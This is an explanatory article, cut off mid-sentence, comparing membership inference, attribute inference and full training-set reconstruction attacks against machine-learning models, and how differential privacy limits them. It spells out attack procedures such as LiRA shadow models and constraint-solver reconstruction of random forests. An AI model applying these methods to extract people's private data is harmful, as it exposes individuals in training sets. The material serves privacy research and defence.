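# Recovering a whole training set from a differentially private model, compared with membership inference and attribute inference

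## What is each attack trying to recover?

A training set is the collection of examples from which a developer builds a machine-learning model, such as labelled photographs, a body of text, or a table with one row per person. Even if the developer deletes the examples after training and publishes only the model, the people in the data may still be exposed. The model's internal numbers came from the examples, so an attacker who studies those numbers, or only the model's answers, can sometimes work backwards to the examples. A training-set reconstruction attack tries to recover the entire collection. The standard defence is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can change the published result. Developers obtain it by adding random noise during training. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that large technology companies and the US Census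 Bureau already use it. The guarantee applies to one person at a time, whereas a reconstruction attack targets everyone in the training set.

A published average can reveal one person's data. The textbook chapter *Differential Privacy* (2024) gives the example of a company of 25 people that announces an average salary of 500,000 dollars, hires a 26th employee called Rick, and updates the average to 505,000. Anyone who knows the headcount and both averages can work out Rick's salary, which is 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 = 630,000 dollars. Encryption and passwords protect the payroll table, but they don't stop people from inferring private data from published numbers. A trained model is a much larger set of published numbers. The chapter also describes a real case, in which the South Korean company Scatter Lab trained a chatbot on people's KakaoTalk messages. The company tried to remove the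 personal details, but the bot still repeated private conversations to its users.

Suppose a clinic has a table of 100 patients with 15 yes/no answers for each, such as whether they smoke, have diabetes or are over 65. A patient's row is a record, and a single answer in it is an attribute. The table holds 100 × 15 = 1,500 bits and no names. The clinic trains a model to predict one column, say whether the patient will be back within a year, from the other fourteen. The model might be a random forest, which is a set of decision trees that each use yes/no questions to sort patients into end groups called leaves. Forests make leakage easy to picture because each leaf normally stores how many training examples of each class landed in it, as Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests*. If a leaf for diabetic smokers under 65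 contains one returning patient and nobody else, it describes one particular person.

### Four targets on one table

Let Anna be a person who may or may not be one of the 100 patients.

| Attack | What the attacker already has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | all 15 of Anna's answers | whether Anna is in the table (1 bit) |
| Attribute inference | 14 of Anna's answers | the remaining answer (1 bit) |
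| Single-record reconstruction | usually the other 99 records | Anna's whole record (15 bits) |
| Full training-set reconstruction | no records | all 100 records (1,500 bits) |

Membership inference tells the attacker nothing new about Anna's answers, but it can link her to the subject of the table. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, take health data as the typical case, because the presence of a record may itself show that somebody was tested or treated. They contrast this with a model trained on pictures that people shared privately on a social network. Everybody may already know that Anna has an account there, so inferring membership is no use to an attacker, but recovering one of the pictures would still be a breach. Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024), in *Attaxonomy*, observe that much of the theory on differential privacy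 nevertheless concentrates on membership.

It is harder to say when attribute inference violates privacy. An attacker who knows that Anna smokes and is over 65 may correctly guess that Anna has lung disease, without the model having leaked anything about Anna. *Differential Privacy* gives a similar example with Rick, now a smoker in a 1950s study that links smoking to cancer. Rick's insurer raises the premium, but the study would have reached the same conclusion without Rick, so the chapter does not count the harm as a privacy violation. Inferring something that would hold for any sample from the same population is called distributional inference. According to the survey *Synthetic Data* (2022), this problem has led many researchers to stop treating attribute inference as a privacy violation.

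A correct guess of Anna's diagnosis doesn't seem enough to show that her record leaked. The baseline success is how often someone with the same 14 answers and general knowledge of the population guesses correctly without seeing the model. An attack must beat this baseline, but that isn't enough either, because the attacker may have learned the link between smoking and lung disease from the model. The cleaner comparison is with a model trained on the other 99 patients. If the attacker can infer Anna's diagnosis just as well from that model, her own record leaked nothing.

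In single-record reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover one person's full record. For a training set of 100 records, Balle and colleagues give the attacker the other 99, and call this an informed adversary (here, an informed attacker). They concede that such an attacker is unrealistic, but study it because a defence that stops it also stops anyone who knows less, and because differential privacy is defined against the same attacker.

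In full reconstruction, the attacker again doesn't know the other 99 records, which changes the task more than the bit counts suggest. An informed attacker can work out what the 99 known patients contributed to the model and examine what is left. Without those records, the attacker has to find 100 records that jointly explain the whole model. Cummings and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had explored this kind of setting much less, even though it is the natural one for attacks on a national census, for example. A recovered row is only a pattern of 15 answers, and linking it to Anna takes outside knowledge. Some rows can also be matched by chance. There are 2^15 = 32,768 possible rows, so an attacker who guesses 100 of them at random will match an average of about 0.3 records from the clinic, and more if the attacker knows which patterns are common.

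All four attacks can be written as one guessing game, as Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues do in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025). The unknown part of the data is drawn at random from the attacker's prior beliefs, the training procedure runs, the attacker guesses, and a score counts the correct guesses. If the unknown part is a coin flip for Anna's presence, the game is membership inference. If it is one answer, with the rest fixed, the game is attribute inference, and if it is every patient's full record, the game is full reconstruction. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) distinguishes the attacks by how many candidates the attacker must choose between. There are two for membership, 32,768 for Anna's complete record, and 2^1500 for the clinic's table.

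Success at one target can carry over to another. Balle and colleagues show that an attacker who can rebuild a record closely can also decide which of two candidates was in the training set, by picking the one closer to the rebuilt record. Using membership inference to reconstruct the data is harder. With a perfect membership test, the attacker could try all 32,768 possible rows and keep those that pass, which would recover the clinic's table apart from duplicates. But if the test wrongly accepts just 1% of the absent rows, the attacker also keeps about 327 false records alongside the 100 true ones. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) proves a general result of this sort, which requires the test's recall and false-positive rate to both be good enough on a deliberately hard set of candidates.

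Some attacks are called reconstruction, or are closely related to it, but do not recover a whole table. Some papers use "model inversion" to mean attribute inference, and others use it to mean producing a typical image of a class. Against a face-recognition model, the second kind of attack produces a composite of what the model associates with the label "Anna", not an individual training photograph. The composite can still do harm when the label is a single person. Text extraction, however, does return real training data. An attacker can give a language model the start of a passage and see whether it completes a credit card number, or sample from it repeatedly and check the output against the training text. *SoK* (2022), which formalises privacy attacks as games, calls these targeted and untargeted reconstruction. The attacker gets verbatim fragments, which is bad for the people in them,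 but the fragments are only a small part of an enormous training set. Property inference targets an overall statistic, such as the share of records from a minority group. NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning (2025) lists property inference, membership inference and data reconstruction separately.

### The differential privacy guarantee

Rick's salary came out because the company published exact averages. With a little noise on each figure, nobody could tell whether the change came from Rick or from the noise. In 2006 Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, turned this idea into a definition. In today's notation, a randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all tables $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

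$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

When $\delta = 0$ and the privacy budget $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.11, so the clinic is at most 11% more likely to publish any given model with Anna's record in the table than without it. The factor is 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\varepsilon = 10$.

The noise needed depends on the sensitivity of the published quantity, which is the most that one record can change it. For a count the sensitivity is 1. The Laplace mechanism adds a random number $y$ with density proportional to $\exp(-|y|\,\varepsilon/\text{sensitivity})$, which peaks sharply at zero. Suppose 37 of the clinic's patients smoke, including Anna, and $\varepsilon = 1$. The clinic draws noise of +1.2 and publishes 38.2. Without Anna the true count would be 36, and publishing 38.2 would have required noise of +2.2.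 The ratio of the two densities is $e^{-1.2}/e^{-2.2} = e$, or about 2.7, which is exactly the factor permitted at $\varepsilon = 1$. For any other published number the ratio also stays between 1/2.7 and 2.7. The noise here has an average size of 1 patient, which hardly matters. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it averages 10 patients, and a count of 37 starts to look rather useless.

When the clinic answers several questions about the same people, the budgets add up. A count of smokers at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a count of diabetics at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ together use a budget of 1. This is sequential composition. To publish all 15 column totals within a budget of 1, the clinic can use only 1/15 on each, and the noise on each total averages 15 patients. Parallel composition covers questions about separate groups. Smokers over 65 and smokers under 65 are different people, so the clinic can use 1 on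 each count and the total is still 1. The private forests that Gorgé and colleagues attack rely on both rules. Every tree sorts the whole table, so ten trees with a total budget of 1 get 0.1 each. The leaves within a tree hold different patients, so each leaf count can use the tree's full 0.1.

Any computation on the published output that doesn't go back to the data is called post-processing, and it can't weaken the guarantee. The clinic can round 38.2 to 38, for example, without weakening it. An attacker's calculations are post-processing too, so the bound holds against any amount of computing power and against attacks nobody has invented yet.

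The $\delta$ term allows the bound to fail slightly, and people usually read it as a small probability that the protection breaks down. It has to be very small. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a procedure that picks one row at random and publishes it in full. On the clinic's table, swapping one patient's record changes the distribution of outputs by only 1/100, so this procedure satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.01$ even though it exposes a patient every time.

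For neural networks the usual method is DP-SGD, a private version of stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure that improves a model in many small steps. In each step the developer

1. draws a random batch of records,
2. computes for each record its gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters should move to fit that record better,
3. clips every gradient to a maximum length $C$, so that no record can pull harder than that,
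4. adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$, and moves the parameters by the result.

Clipping limits how much one example can change a training step, just as sensitivity bounds how much one person can change a count. Each step uses some of the privacy budget, and a program called a privacy accountant computes the total over the hundreds or thousands of steps. Because the noise is Gaussian, the total includes a $\delta$ above zero.

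### Adding a person or swapping one

The phrase "differ in one record" has two common readings. Under add/remove, $D'$ is the clinic's table with one patient added or removed, so it has 101 or 99 rows. Under replace-one, $D'$ is the table with one row swapped for another, so it still has 100 rows. Dwork and colleagues used replace-one, and most deep-learning software uses add/remove.

A swap is a removal followed by an addition. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) uses this to show that an add/remove guarantee of $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ implies a replace-one guarantee of $(2\varepsilon, (1+e^{\varepsilon})\delta)$. A clinic that reports $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$ under add/remove therefore has, at worst, $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta$ of about $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$ under replace-one. Sensitivity doubles in the same way in a table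 of patient counts by age band. Removing Anna lowers one count by 1, but swapping her for someone in another band also raises a second count by 1, so the sensitivity is 2.

*How to DP-fy ML* (2023) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) both call replace-one roughly twice as strong as add/remove. This can mislead because the comparison is at equal $\varepsilon$, where a replace-one guarantee of 1 is stronger than an add/remove guarantee of 1. Converting an existing add/remove guarantee to replace-one gives a larger $\varepsilon$ but doesn't make the guarantee any stronger.

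The choice between add/remove and replace-one privacy accounting matters for attribute inference. An attacker trying to recover Anna's missing answer assumes she is in the table, so the two tables to tell apart hold the same 100 patients and differ only in one of Anna's answers, which is a replacement. In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) trained 2,500 models per trial, half with a target record and half with a replacement designed to be as distinguishable as possible. They then estimated the privacy loss from how well an observer could tell the halves apart. For an image classifier fine-tuned on 500 pictures, the measured loss exceeded the add/remove budget and stayed close to the replace-one budget. For a network trained from scratch on shopping records, replacement records were not enough to exceed the add/remove budget, and only artificial gradients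 planted during training did so. An attacker who can only change a record therefore won't always exceed the add/remove budget. Doubling that budget gives an upper bound on the replace-one budget, and for DP-SGD, direct replace-one accounting gave a tighter figure.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model's internal parameters, which for the clinic's forest are every tree's questions and every leaf's counts. An attacker with black-box access can only send queries and read the outputs. For the forest, that means typing in a patient's answers and getting back a prediction, perhaps with a probability. Attackers can get white-box access in practice because, as Balle and colleagues point out, developers often publish models outright, and people can reverse-engineer the ones that ship inside products.

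Researchers define "white-box" and "black-box" differently. In *Attaxonomy*, Cummings and colleagues call an attacker white-box if it sees the intermediate computations, such as the gradient of each training batch, and black-box if it has only the finished parameters. Querying the model is a further, weaker category. Gorgé and colleagues give their attacker the finished forest with its noisy leaf counts and call this white-box access, but under the definitions in *Attaxonomy* it would be black-box.

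## How do membership inference and attribute inference work?

A model usually fits its training examples better than new ones, and the simplest membership attack uses that gap. The standard measure of fit is the loss, which is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability. Suppose Anna came back to the clinic within a year. If the clinic's model gives that outcome a probability of 95%, the loss on her record is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. At 60%, it would be about 0.51.

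Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, turned this into a test that takes a single query. The attacker already has Anna's complete record. They send fourteen of her answers to the model, which predicts the fifteenth, and compute the loss on that prediction. They also need the model's average loss on its training data, which developers often publish. If Anna's loss is lower than the average, the attacker guesses that she was in the table, and otherwise that she wasn't.

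Yeom and colleagues tried this on image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, 87% of the images that the attack labelled as members were members. On handwritten digits the figure was 50.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The digit classifiers did almost as well on new images as on old ones, so the attack could barely tell members from non-members.

A single loss threshold treats all records alike, but some are much easier to predict than others. A healthy 30-year-old who is unlikely to return to the clinic has a low loss whether or not the clinic trained on her record. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, trained a classifier on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. The loss threshold was right about 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest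 loss, where the attack should be most accurate, it was right only 48% of the time.

Average accuracy doesn't show whether an attack can identify any members with confidence. Carlini and colleagues compare an attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about the rest with one that is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the second attack is useless. They therefore fix a very low false-positive rate, such as wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members, and count how many members the attack finds at that rate.

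### Comparing models with and without the record

Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), sets a separate standard for each record. To test Anna, the attacker

1. gathers data from the same population as the clinic's patients and trains many imitations of the clinic's model, called shadow models, half of them with Anna's record and half without,
2. asks each shadow model for the probability $p$ that it gives to Anna's true outcome, and converts it to $\phi = \log(p/(1-p))$, because these values roughly follow a bell curve,
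3. fits one bell curve to the values from models trained with Anna and another to the values from models trained without her,
4. queries the clinic's real model for the same number, $\phi_{\text{obs}}$, and computes

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\phi_{\text{obs}} \mid \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}}))}{p(\phi_{\text{obs}} \mid \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}}))}.$$

The attacker declares Anna a member if the output score exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose the shadow models trained with Anna average 3, those trained without her average 1, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The clinic's model gives her outcome a probability of 95%, so $\phi_{\text{obs}} = \log 19 \approx 2.94$. The first curve is about 6.6 times as high as the second at that point, which is decent evidence that she was in the table. If the two averages had been 3 and 2.9, the same 95%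 would have been almost no evidence.

With 256 shadow models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of a CIFAR-10 classifier's training images and 27.6% of a CIFAR-100 classifier's. The loss threshold found practically none. The attacker doesn't need any of the real training data, since LiRA did just as well when the shadow models trained only on other images from the same source. Unusual records are the most exposed. Mislabelled images that Carlini and colleagues planted in a training set were much easier to detect than ordinary ones.

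LiRA is still the usual benchmark for membership inference attacks. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), researchers widely regard it as the strongest black-box attack at very low false-positive rates, and white-box access adds little because a record's final loss is the best single indicator of membership. LiRA's main drawback is the computation needed to train its many shadow models. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes an alternative, RMIA, which compares the target record with many others from the population and achieves similar power with far fewer shadow models.

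### Membership attacks on private models

Jayaraman and Evans (2019) made the first systematic measurements on private models in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*. They trained logistic regressions and small neural networks on 10,000 records, clipped the gradients and added noise, and varied ε from 0.01 to 1,000. The attacker then had to distinguish those 10,000 records from 10,000 others. Without noise, the loss-threshold attack identified 7,716 of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 records used to train a neural network, and 94% of its "member" guesses were right. At ε = 1,000, under the accounting method that needed the least noise, the true-positive rate still exceeded the false-positive rate by 40 percentage points. Small values of ε stopped the attacks, but no network learned anything useful on CIFAR-100 until ε reached about 100.

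LiRA is stronger than those earlier attacks, but it has had little success against DP-SGD. Carlini and colleagues found that clipping alone weakened it considerably, and that a very small amount of noise reduced it to chance on CIFAR-10, even though the formal ε at that noise level was enormous. In *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), the models were trained at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and most attacks used 128 shadow models. No LiRA variant came close to the success that this privacy budget theoretically permits. In *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026), four strong attacks, each using 64 shadow models, performed close to random guessing on four test problems at ε of roughly 6 to 9.

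Private tree models show a similar result, but the evidence is weaker. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) reports LiRA tests with 100 shadow models on four datasets, with ε from 0.001 to 1. Membership guesses were at chance in every test. On three of the datasets, the attack also failed against forests without noise, so those results can't show that noise caused the failure. LiRA also uses only the model's prediction for the candidate record, not the leaf counts.

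When one attack performs no better than chance, other attacks may still succeed. The differential privacy guarantee has to hold for the most exposed record possible and for an attacker who may see every noisy gradient, whereas most of these tests used ordinary records and gave the attacker only the finished model. Pradhan and colleagues did measure a privacy loss close to the theoretical limit, but with target records they had designed to be easy to tell apart. For typical people in a training set, a moderate privacy budget seems to stop the membership attacks that researchers have tried, though this is much weaker than a proof.

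### Large language models

Membership inference is also hard against large language models, even without differential privacy. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that bigger models train on more data and pass over it fewer times, so each example has less effect on the model. For years nobody knew whether attacks did poorly for this reason or because the attacks themselves were weak, since LiRA requires many shadow models and training even one large model is expensive.

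In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, with up to 50 million examples per training set, and used 128 shadow models per attack. They measured the probability that LiRA ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance. For models that saw each example once, as is common in large training runs, this probability ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 across model sizes. Repeated passes over the data raised it, from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten for a model with 140 million parameters.

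None of these models had any privacy protection, so differential privacy does not explain LiRA's modest scores here. The results show that the size of the dataset alone can keep membership scores low. The largest model has a billion parameters, which is small compared with current commercial systems, and nobody has published an attack of this strength on one of those.

### Trying each value of the missing attribute

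Suppose the attacker knows everything in Anna's record except whether she has diabetes. The standard attribute attack fills in each possible value, queries the model with each completed record, and picks the value for which the model best predicts the actual outcome. If the clinic's model gives Anna's return a probability of 90% with "diabetes: yes" and 60% with "diabetes: no", the attacker guesses yes.

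This ignores how common diabetes is. If only 10% of patients with Anna's other answers have it, the attacker should multiply each fit by the prior probability of that answer. This gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for yes and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for no, so the guess changes to no. Most versions of the attack use some weighting like this, and it often decides the answer.

Yeom and colleagues tested a weighted version of the attack on data from 4,819 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner. The model predicted each patient's dose, and the attacker tried to infer a genetic variant from the dose and the other fields. The attack did better on patients in the training set than on others, and the gap widened as the model overfitted. They call this gap the attacker's advantage. It is a sensible measure because it excludes whatever the attacker could infer about anyone. When an attribute has a very strong effect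 on the model's output, the attacker guesses it correctly for members and non-members alike, and the advantage goes to zero.

In 2019, Jayaraman and Evans tested attribute inference on differentially private logistic regression models trained on CIFAR-100. The attacker's advantage was about half a percentage point at ε = 10, which is within measurement error, and about nine points at ε = 1,000. These ε values use the simplest way of adding up the privacy budget. The attacker guessed image features because the data had no obviously private column.

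### Is attribute inference just imputation?

Since the 1970s, statisticians have filled gaps in survey data by predicting the missing answer from the others, which is called imputation. An attribute inference attack also predicts a missing value, but it uses a trained model to do so. However, the guess may be just as accurate if the person was not in the training set, or even without the model.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested this. They trained neural networks on 50,000 records from each of two datasets, one of Texas hospital patients and one from the US census. For comparison, they trained a separate imputation network to predict the missing field from a sample of other people's records, without access to the target model. On the Texas data, where 28% of patients are Hispanic, always answering "not Hispanic" is right 72% of the time.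 Imputation also scored 72%, the best existing black-box attack scored 74%, and some published attacks scored below 72%.

Average accuracy is a poor measure here too, because an attacker cares most about identifying people with the rarer, more sensitive value. So Jayaraman and Evans had each method search 10,000 training records for the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic, then counted how many were. Both attacks in the table also use the imputation network's output. The white-box attack looks for the ten neurons in the model whose activity best tracks the sensitive value.

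| Records the attacker holds from the same population | Imputation, no model | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

With 50 records, the white-box attack was right twice as often as imputation, so access to the model clearly helped the attacker. With 5,000 records, access made no real difference. Without the imputation network, the black-box attack did not beat random guessing at any size.

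Jayaraman and Evans conclude that the model mostly revealed how attributes correlate in the population, which a well-informed attacker already knows. They also report that differentially private training did not substantially reduce the white-box risk. This makes sense, because the added noise hides each record's contribution, and no single record is responsible for a pattern across 50,000 patients.

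They still count this as a privacy risk, since a stranger can now guess a patient's ethnicity more accurately than before. On the narrower question of whether a model reveals its training records, the objection seems right about the black-box attacks, and the white-box gains don't refute it. They compare having the model with not having it, so they can't isolate what any one patient's record added. Claims to have rebuilt a whole table have the same problem.

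### What success at one target gives the attacker at the others

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes membership inference as the most general form of leakage, and attribute inference and data extraction as stronger attacks, because a stronger attack can be used to carry out a weaker one.

Suppose an attribute inference attack guesses diabetes correctly for 80% of patients in the clinic's table and 65% of patients outside it, an advantage of 15 points. Someone who holds Anna's complete record can use this attack for membership inference by hiding her diabetes answer, running the attack, and guessing that she is in the table if the result is correct. This membership test flags 80% of members and 65% of non-members, so its advantage is also 15 points. Yeom and colleagues prove that the two advantages are always equal under their definitions.

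An attacker can also use a membership test to infer an attribute. Given fourteen of Anna's answers, the attacker picks a random value for the fifteenth, runs the test on the completed record, and keeps the value if the test returns "member". With $m$ possible values, this method's advantage is $1/m$ of the original, so 15 points become 7.5 for a yes/no answer. Testing every possible value can do better, and on the warfarin data it beat the direct attribute attack. Neither method extends well to a complete record, which has too many possible values.

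Of the three attacks, reconstruction gives the attacker the most information. An attacker who has correctly rebuilt the clinic's table can find Anna's row using the answers they already know and read the rest of her answers from it, provided no other patient matches on the known answers. If the attacker has her full record, they can also check whether it appears in the table to determine whether she was in the training set.

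Preventing membership inference also limits reconstruction, because a reconstruction attack can be used as a membership test. Suppose an attack outputs Anna's exact row 30% of the time when she is in the table and 1% of the time when she isn't. Running it and checking for her row is then a membership test with an advantage of 29 percentage points. So if no membership test can work on Anna, no reconstruction attack can output her row more often than it would if she weren't in the table. An attacker may still produce her row by luck or from knowledge of the population.

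The argument needs protection for every record against every test, and a low average score doesn't provide that. For example, a membership test based on the earlier procedure, which publishes one of the 100 rows at random, catches 1% of members and flags almost nobody else. The procedure therefore looks nearly harmless on average, even though it reveals one patient's whole record.

Being able to infer membership does not mean an attacker can extract training records, because a membership test needs a candidate record to begin with. In an early case from genetics, researchers could tell whether a given person had contributed to a mixture of many people's DNA, but they needed that person's DNA to do it. In a more recent study by Hayes and colleagues, 713 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training set of a 140-million-parameter model really were in it. They then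 checked how likely the model was to produce each text. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of generating even the easiest member to extract once.

As an extreme case, Yeom and colleagues rigged a training algorithm so that anyone with a secret key could check whether an image had been in the training set. On CIFAR-100 the check had an advantage of 0.98, so somebody with the key could test a photograph almost perfectly, and the classifier lost only about 3 points of accuracy. The key would not help somebody who had no photograph to test, because the number of possible images of that size has more than 7,000 digits, which is too many to try.

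Attribute inference can also succeed without revealing whether a person was in the training set. The imputation network in the Texas experiment was right about 62 of its top 100 patients without access to the model. It would do about as well on similar patients who were not in the training set, so a correct guess of Anna's ethnicity is not evidence that the hospital's model trained on her record.

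## How can a whole training set be recovered when no noise is added?

Membership and attribute inference both start from a record that the attacker already holds, at least in part. An attacker who wants the clinic's whole table has no such record, and there are 2^1500 possible tables, far too many to try. But every number the clinic publishes rules some tables out. If 37 patients smoke, any table with 36 smokers is wrong. The attacker can use the published numbers as constraints and search for a table that satisfies all of them. The search recovers the true table if it is the only one that fits, but if many fit, the attacker may well find a wrong one and not notice. Researchers have tried this on published counts, random forests and neural networks.

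### One secret answer per person

The oldest attack targets a single column. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, considered a database that holds one secret bit per person and answers counting questions with some error. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, describe the attack in a form close to real ones, where the attacker already knows every other field. In the clinic's case, the attacker knows fourteen answers for each of the 100 patients and wants the diabetes column. This is attribute inference on everybody at once, and it is much easier than recovering the table without knowing any of the fields.

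The attacker needs the public fields because the questions can't name anyone. They can only describe people, as in "how many smokers over 65 have diabetes?" If the answers are exact and Anna is the only smoker over 65, that question gives her away immediately. If the answers contain errors, the attacker has to combine several. Take four patients:

| Patient | Smokes (known) | Over 65 (known) | Diabetes (secret) |
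|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | yes |
| David | no | no | yes |

The clinic answers three questions, and the attacker knows that each answer is off by at most 0.6.

- Smokers with diabetes: the clinic publishes 0.5, so the true count is 0 or 1.
- Patients under 65 with diabetes: the clinic publishes 0.5, so the true count is 0 or 1.
- All patients with diabetes: the clinic publishes 3.5, so the true count is 3 or 4.

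No single answer determines any patient's diagnosis. But if at least three patients have diabetes and at most one of them smokes, then the two non-smokers, Carla and David, both have it, along with exactly one smoker. David is under 65, and at most one patient under 65 has diabetes, so the smoker can't be Ben, who is also under 65, and must be Anna.

With four people, the attacker could also try all 16 possible columns. For 100 people there are 2^100, too many to try, so the practical attack uses a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Each secret can be any number between 0 and 1, and the totals must lie within the error limit of the published answers. The attacker then rounds each value in the solution to 0 or 1. Writing $a, b, c, d$ for the four secrets, the constraints that matter here are $a+b \le 1.1$, $b+d \le 1.1$ and $a+b+c+d \ge 2.9$. They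 force $a$, $c$ and $d$ to be at least 0.8 and $b$ to be at most 0.3, so every solution rounds to the true column.

The amount of error needed to defeat the attack depends on how many questions the attacker can ask. If the attacker asks about every possible group of the $n$ people, which takes $2^n$ questions, and each answer is off by at most $\alpha n$, the attacker gets at most $4\alpha n$ of the secrets wrong. Suppose a guessed column is wrong for more than $4\alpha n$ people. Then it must be wrong in the same direction for more than $2\alpha n$ of them, say by marking them healthy when they have diabetes. One of the questions covers exactly those people. The guess gives a count of 0 for that question, but the true count is above $2\alpha n$, so they can't both be within $\alpha n$ of the published answer, and the attacker rejects the guess. On the clinic's table, answers off by up to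 5 patients would still expose at least 80 of the 100 diagnoses, though the attacker would need about 10^30 questions.

The linear program needs only as many randomly chosen questions as there are people, up to a constant factor, but it needs more accurate answers. If the answers are off by at most $E$, the attacker gets the wrong secret for on the order of $E^2$ people, so the attack recovers nearly everything when $E$ is well below $\sqrt{n}$. In a database of a million people, $\sqrt{n}$ is 1,000. Counts that are off by up to 100 would leave roughly 10,000 wrong secrets, or 1% of the total, again up to a constant factor.

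Cohen and colleagues also explain why the attack can't do much better than this. A curator could secretly pick half of the people at random, answer every question from that half, and double the counts. For $k$ questions the error is of order $\sqrt{n \log k}$, which is $\sqrt{n}$ up to a logarithmic factor when the number of questions is polynomial. Nobody can recover 75% of the secrets from those answers, because half of the secrets were never used to compute them. But the answers may still reveal everything about the people who were picked, so enough error to prevent reconstruction doesn't guarantee privacy.

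The attack works even if only 75% of the answers are accurate, or 51% if the attacker has unlimited computing time. It also works with ordinary counts over combinations of a few attributes instead of random questions. If the secret bit records whether each person on a public list is in the dataset, the same method infers membership for the whole list. Some sets of questions, such as histograms, are safer because they allow differentially private answers with error far below $\sqrt{n}$. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) adds that the theory does not imply that every database is uniquely recoverable.

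The attack has also worked in practice. Some of the researchers behind *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* used it against Diffix, a family of commercial systems built to answer questions about private data safely. In 2018 the US Census Bureau ran a much larger demonstration on its own statistics, which led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census.

### Counting records in the leaves of a forest

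A random forest's leaves hold counts too, and the attacker no longer needs public columns, because the path to a leaf already lists some attributes of the records in it. Suppose the clinic trains a forest on the same four patients to predict who comes back within a year, and only Anna did. The first two trees have these leaves:

| Tree | Path to the leaf | Returned | Did not return |
|---|---|---|---|
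| 1 | non-smoker | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | smoker, over 65 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | smoker, under 65 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | no diabetes | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | diabetes, under 65 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | diabetes, over 65, smoker | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | diabetes, over 65, non-smoker | 0 | 1 |

Tree 2 gives all three attributes of Anna, the patient who returned. The other three patients are harder to recover, because nothing in the forest links a patient in one tree to the same patient in the other. Tree 1 has a smoker under 65 who did not return. In tree 2, this could be the patient without diabetes or the patient under 65 with diabetes. The first choice determines the rest of the table and gives the true one. The second makes the patient without diabetes a non-smoker of unknown age group, which gives two more tables, so three tables fit both trees. A third tree that splits on smoking and then on diabetes, with a leaf for one smoker without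 diabetes who did not return, would rule out the two false tables.

Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, automated this reasoning in a program called DRAFT. The attacker has the finished forest, including its counts, and knows which values each attribute can take. The widely used scikit-learn library stores the counts by default. DRAFT then

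1. sets up a blank table with one row per training record, in which every cell is an unknown,
2. adds unknowns for the leaf that each row reaches in each tree,
3. requires a row that reaches a leaf to have the attribute values on the path to it,
4. requires the rows in each leaf to add up to the stored count for each class,
5. passes all of this to a constraint solver, a general-purpose program that fills in values, works out what they imply elsewhere, and backtracks when it hits a contradiction.

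Ferry and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance. In practice the solver was fast on theirs. They sampled 100 records at a time from three public datasets, converted the attributes to yes/no values, and trained forests of up to 100 trees. When every tree trained on all the records, the reconstruction error was zero on all three datasets for the deepest forests. Every attribute of every record was right. They then tried larger training sets, with 100 trees of unlimited depth:

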